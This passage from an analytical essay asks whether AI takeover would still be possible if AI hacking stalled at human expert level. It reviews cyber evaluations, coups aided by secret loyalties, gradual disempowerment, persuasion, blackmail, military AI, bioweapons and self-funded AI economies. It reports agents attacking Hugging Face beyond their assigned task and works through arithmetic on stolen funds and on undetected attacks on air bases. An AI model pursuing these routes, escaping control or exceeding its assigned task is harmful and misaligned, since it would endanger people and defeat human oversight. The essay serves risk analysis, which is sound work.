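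Stealing large sums may take different skills. North Korea's biggest thefts usually began when someone deceived an employee, but Zero Energy had no employees to deceive. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC counts deceptive messages and misused accounts among the four main ways attackers get into large organisations. An attacker who lies well might therefore do better than AISI's results suggest, and one who can only find technical flaws might get into a bank's network but fail to move its money.

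The evidence on how well AI can maintain access is much weaker. A decisive strike might require keeping 20 footholds hidden for six months, but successful Zero Energy runs usually ended within two days, and the Hugging Face attack lasted only a few days. OC2 is therefore a cautious estimate, and AI may be better at staying hidden than that rating. AISI could learn more by adding defenders and leaving the models in a network for months, but such a test would be expensive.

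The ability to cause physical damage is the hardest to grade because Cooling Tower is the only public test here that involves industrial equipment. Completing it suggests that a model could send harmful commands to a badly protected plant. Breaking the machinery would be much harder, and no public test or incident shows an AI doing it.

### Sceptics and newer results

Several experts were unimpressed by AI hacking in 2025. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Transformer about attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself. He said the results were "not zero, but they're not great". Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, thought AI was far from acting without a human to give it a purpose.

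Newer results have made Schneier's judgement outdated. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much harder one on every attempt in November. Schneier has changed his view too, and he now writes in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that AI models can break into networks, steal data and destroy systems with little detailed direction. He still thinks AI could help defenders greatly by finding and fixing flaws.

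Jánošík's view has held up better, since there is no confirmed public case of an AI starting a long hacking campaign entirely for its own purposes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target nobody had assigned them, so they needed less direction than he might have expected, but people had given them the test that led to the attack.

Some doubts raised in 2026 also soon became outdated. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from AISI's tests that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself. Eight months later, AISI announced that the Astra models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The April conclusion may still hold for networks with an alert security team, since nobody has published a test of these models on such a network.

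Epoch reported in June that the lead developer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. His view is a reason not to treat every flaw an AI finds as proof of a breakthrough. But curl had been checked unusually well, so a model that finds little there could still find serious flaws in a small company's software.

John Halstead of GovAI made a different argument in 2025. He told Transformer that attacking the most important infrastructure would take many kinds of skill and a lot of independent work in unfamiliar systems, and that an AI able to do this would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which can match people at most intellectual work). The Zero Energy results weaken part of his argument, because the Astra models did independent research in an unfamiliar network. But that network was small and undefended. An attack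 on a national grid would involve dozens or hundreds of such networks, along with equipment the models have never had to break.

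## Takeover scenarios with hacking held at human level

AI's skill at breaking into networks is now at about OC3, with some parts nearer OC4. It may keep improving, but this thought experiment assumes a limit. In one version, no AI hacking operation is ever better than OC4, the level of many leading state-sponsored groups. In a more generous version, the limit is OC5, the level of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. In both versions, the AI can run as many operations at once as its computing power allows.

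### What thousands of competent teams could do

An OC4 operation takes 100 people working for a year. Suppose one copy of an AI does the work of one of those people but works around the clock, which is 8,760 hours a year instead of about 2,000. After stealing $2 billion, an AI could rent enough GPUs to hold about 3,400 copies of a large model.

- Labour: 3,400 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = about 14,900 person-years
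- OC4 operations: 14,900 ÷ 100 = about 149 a year

A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so one very large theft could pay for about as much hacking labour as a major state has. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky imagines would provide much more. Cold Takes says they would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1.

That much labour would make tailoring much less of a problem, because a separate team could study each power station.

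Attacks that require patience would also become easier. In the XZ Utils attack, somebody spent years winning the trust of a volunteer programmer to hide a backdoor in software that millions of Linux computers use. An AI could attempt hundreds of these deceptions at once.

Using more teams can also make up for mediocre skill. Suppose an AI has to disable 20 air bases to protect its data centre, and a single team has only a 50% chance of disabling each one. The AI could send eight teams to every base.

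- Chance that at least one of eight teams disables a given base: 1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%
- Chance of disabling all 20: 0.996²⁰ = 92%

This works only if the teams fail independently and nobody notices them. If each of the 160 teams had a 1% chance of alerting the whole air force, the AI would have only a 20% chance of keeping the attack a surprise, compared with 82% if it sent 20 teams.

Extra teams don't help against a target that no remote attack can disable. Suppose each of the 20 bases has a 5% chance of being such a target, perhaps because its aircraft can take off without any networked computer. The AI's chance of disabling all 20 would then be at most 36% (0.95²⁰), however many teams it used.

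Air gaps and mechanical safeguards create limits of this kind, although more teams would have more chances to trick or bribe someone into carrying malware across an air gap. Even if every attack worked, the AI would need force to stop soldiers and engineers from fighting back.

Raising the limit to OC5 would make well-protected networks easier to enter. Nobody knows what thousands of OC5 operations at once would do, but they might black out several countries and ground much of an air force. The AI would still lack physical force, so it would probably need other means to finish the takeover.

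### Authority that people hand over

An AI doesn't have to hack a system that people have put it in charge of. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control by putting AI in charge of such systems, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

They argue that governments and companies serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions depend on people's work and spending. A coffee company needs farmers, baristas and customers who earn enough to buy coffee. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

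If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, this dependence would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws protecting human workers.

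People might lose their influence but remain comfortable, perhaps by living on government payments. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford basic necessities.

This route needs no hacking, so neither limit affects it. But it is supported mostly by argument. The figures for wages and spending show how much the economy depends on people today, and labour's share of income has survived many new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move into more complex jobs, whereas AI might do those jobs too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

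The loss may also not be permanent. As long as soldiers and engineers obeyed a human government, it could shut down the data centres, even if the economy collapsed as a result. Economic pressure might make a government reluctant to do this, but it would still be able to. People would lose that ability only if AI also ran the police and army, or if people could not survive the shutdown.

### A small group that seizes a state

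*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. A summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, but AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse.

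*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. *Secret loyalties*, which developers hide in an AI so that it serves a particular person, would make any of these plots harder to detect.

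How much hacking a takeover needs depends on who is plotting it. A president who can lawfully give orders to AI-controlled troops needs none. The head of an AI company might be able to insert a secret loyalty into the company's models without hacking, but an outsider might need an OC4 or OC5 operation to do the same.

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in planning, weapons development and hacking. If hacking stayed at human level, a private group might be unable to disable the national army and so lose to it. This limit would hinder an elected leader with obedient AI officials much less. People have seized states many times without AI, so the danger is real, but nobody has done it with an army that could not refuse orders.

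A successful coup would still leave humans in charge, so it would not by itself disempower humanity. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that it could easily lead to disempowerment, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control the AI afterwards. The reader adds that if the AI then handed power to the plotters, this would suggest it was obedient.

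A coup in one country would also leave every other country's armed forces intact. To disempower all humans, the AI would have to conquer those countries, win them over or stage coups there too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for AIs with the same secret loyalty to control all of those systems.

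### Persuading and recruiting people

An AI could also get people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes.

AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

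The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, so its messages were about as good as those of very good humans. An AI limited to human-quality hacking could have the same kind of advantage wherever volume helps.

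However, among participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and people will give up a few pence much more readily than they will commit treason.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people without having to persuade them by argument, such as by offering them money-making inventions, blackmailing them, or promising to treat them well after the takeover. The American laptop farms that help North Korea's IT workers show that a hostile employer can find helpers abroad. The AI would need only OC2 or OC3 hacking to steal money for wages or secrets for blackmail, and it might earn the money lawfully instead.

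People who will rent a building for an AI may not fight for it, and any of them could go to the police. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks may keep a persuasive AI from reaching the people it wants. A few generals who control weapons would help it more than thousands of sympathetic strangers, but the generals would be harder to reach and would have advisers telling them not to listen.

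### Weapons that AI already controls

An AI that already flies an army's drones doesn't need to hack them. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that if militaries used AI widely, AIs might fairly easily defend territory with the equipment they already operated. They could also work with human manufacturers to build robots with hidden back doors. Adding the back doors might take OC3 or OC4 skill, or much less if the AI had designed the robots' software.

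Ukraine has used cheap drones to destroy Russian bombers able to carry nuclear weapons, which shows that small machines can do serious damage to a major power's forces. It is much weaker evidence that drones could fight a war without human help, because people planned the operation and got the drones to their targets. People still refuel, load and repair most weapons, and could refuse to if the machines turned on them.

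Rival armies would probably also use different AI systems. If only one rebelled, the others could help defeat it. Karnofsky replies that this defense fails if the AIs share goals that differ from people's and cooperate. They might do so if they were copies of one model, but rival countries have good reason not to buy from the same supplier. This route therefore depends much more on how many weapons people give to AIs, and on whether the AIs cooperate, than on how well the AIs hack.

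### Biological weapons and RAND's study of extinction

Many takeover scenarios use a biological weapon to defeat people because it could spread without an army. Hacking might supply money or help hide the preparations, but most of the work is physical, so an AI would need human helpers or capable robots.

RAND considered this route in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try to.

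Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a biological attack could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether a biological attack was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

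The third route was to heat the planet by manufacturing extremely powerful greenhouse gases. The team concluded that this could cause extinction but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

According to the report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over the important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
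- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Hacking could help an AI control physical systems and stay hidden, but people might also give it that control. Hacking could not replace the people who maintain the infrastructure AI depends on. According to the report, that infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. A biological attack is therefore a poor choice for an AI trying to survive, unless it already has robots that can run power stations and repair its hardware.

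Extinction is much harder to cause than disempowerment. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered.

This is a good objection to using RAND's study to dismiss the risk of takeover. An AI that only wanted control could also leave its maintainers alive and make them work. But the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, so although the example shows that a conqueror may not need to kill many people, it doesn't show that an AI could conquer a country without an army.

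An AI might threaten a biological attack instead of carrying one out. That would keep the people who maintain its hardware alive, but people would have to believe the threat and keep obeying for years. They might instead decide that bombing the hardware was safer than letting the AI prepare.

### An AI economy with its own factories

An AI could put off a confrontation while it slowly builds what it needs to win. Karnofsky imagines AIs using their protected property to run factories, do research and build robots. They might spread across several sites, some underground, and eventually have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today.

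Hacking would matter mainly at the start. The AI could pay for its first servers with money it stole through OC2 or OC3 hacking, or with money it earned. After that, it would mostly need profitable businesses, skilled research and people willing to sell it land and machines. This route could also provide the robots that a biological attack would require.

An AI that started small would take a long time to match the spending of the largest tech companies. Suppose it spends $50 million a year, about what Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost. To reach the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, its spending would have to double about 14 times. That would take 14 years if it doubled every year, or three and a half years if it doubled every three months.

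Few businesses grow that fast for that long, and one that did would attract a lot of attention. It would also need chips, and governments already restrict who can buy the best ones. An AI that people had put in charge of large companies would have a much easier start because it would have factories, customers and a lawful reason to expand. The slow route is therefore most plausible when people have already given AI a lot of authority.

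There is little direct evidence for it, because no AI has run a large industrial economy. The huge population of AIs Karnofsky imagines might match humanity at computer work, but it would still have to wait for people or robots to pour concrete and install power lines.

### Whether hacking could stop at human level by itself

The thought experiment may separate abilities that improve together. Planning a long intrusion takes patience, judgement and some understanding of people, which are also useful in politics and war. If AI hacking stayed at OC4 because AI had reached a general limit, AI persuasion, strategy and weapons research might also stay near human level. Takeover plans that need superhuman strategy would then fail, as would those that need superhuman hacking.

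Karnofsky's argument would still work, because it assumes only a large number of human-level AIs. Gradual loss of control might also continue, since a company will replace its workers with AI that is equally good and cheaper.

But abilities can also improve unevenly. The models that beat champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' tests were older than the Astra models that broke into AISI's hardest network. This is only one comparison, and success in online chats is hard to compare with success at hacking, but it suggests that an AI could become very persuasive before it could break into well-protected systems.

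Defenders could also limit what an AI can achieve by hacking without limiting its other abilities. If they used AI to fix security flaws quickly, even a brilliant AI hacker might achieve no more than a good human team does now, but the same AI could still be an excellent negotiator or weapons designer. Limiting hacking through better computer security would therefore leave more takeover routes open than limiting it through weaker AI.

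A limit at OC4 might not last either, because thousands of teams sharing their discoveries might eventually produce some of the knowledge that sets OC5 apart.

The table gives rough judgements for each kind of scenario, assuming that hacking stays at OC4 or OC5 and other abilities can keep improving.

| Scenario type | Hacking needed | Survives the limit? | What it depends on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
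| Hacking alone disables human opposition | Beyond OC5 in breadth and reliability | No at OC4; probably not at OC5 | Nothing, which is why it fails |
| People gradually hand over authority | None | Yes | AI replacing most human work, and people being unable to reverse it |
| A small group seizes a state | None for some insiders; OC4 to OC5 for outsiders | Yes for insiders; doubtful for outsiders | Obedient AI officials and soldiers, then AI taking power from the group and beating other states |
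| AI persuades and recruits people | OC2 to OC3, or none | Yes, but probably not sufficient alone | Loyal helpers with real power |
| AI turns weapons it already runs on people | None, or OC3 to OC4 for back doors | Yes | Widespread military use of AI, and cooperation between AI systems |
| Biological weapon | OC2 to OC3 for money and cover, or none | Yes | Physical work by helpers or robots, and a way to run without human maintainers |
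| AI economy builds its own physical base | OC2 to OC3 at the start, or none | Yes | Years of growth that governments allow or fail to notice |
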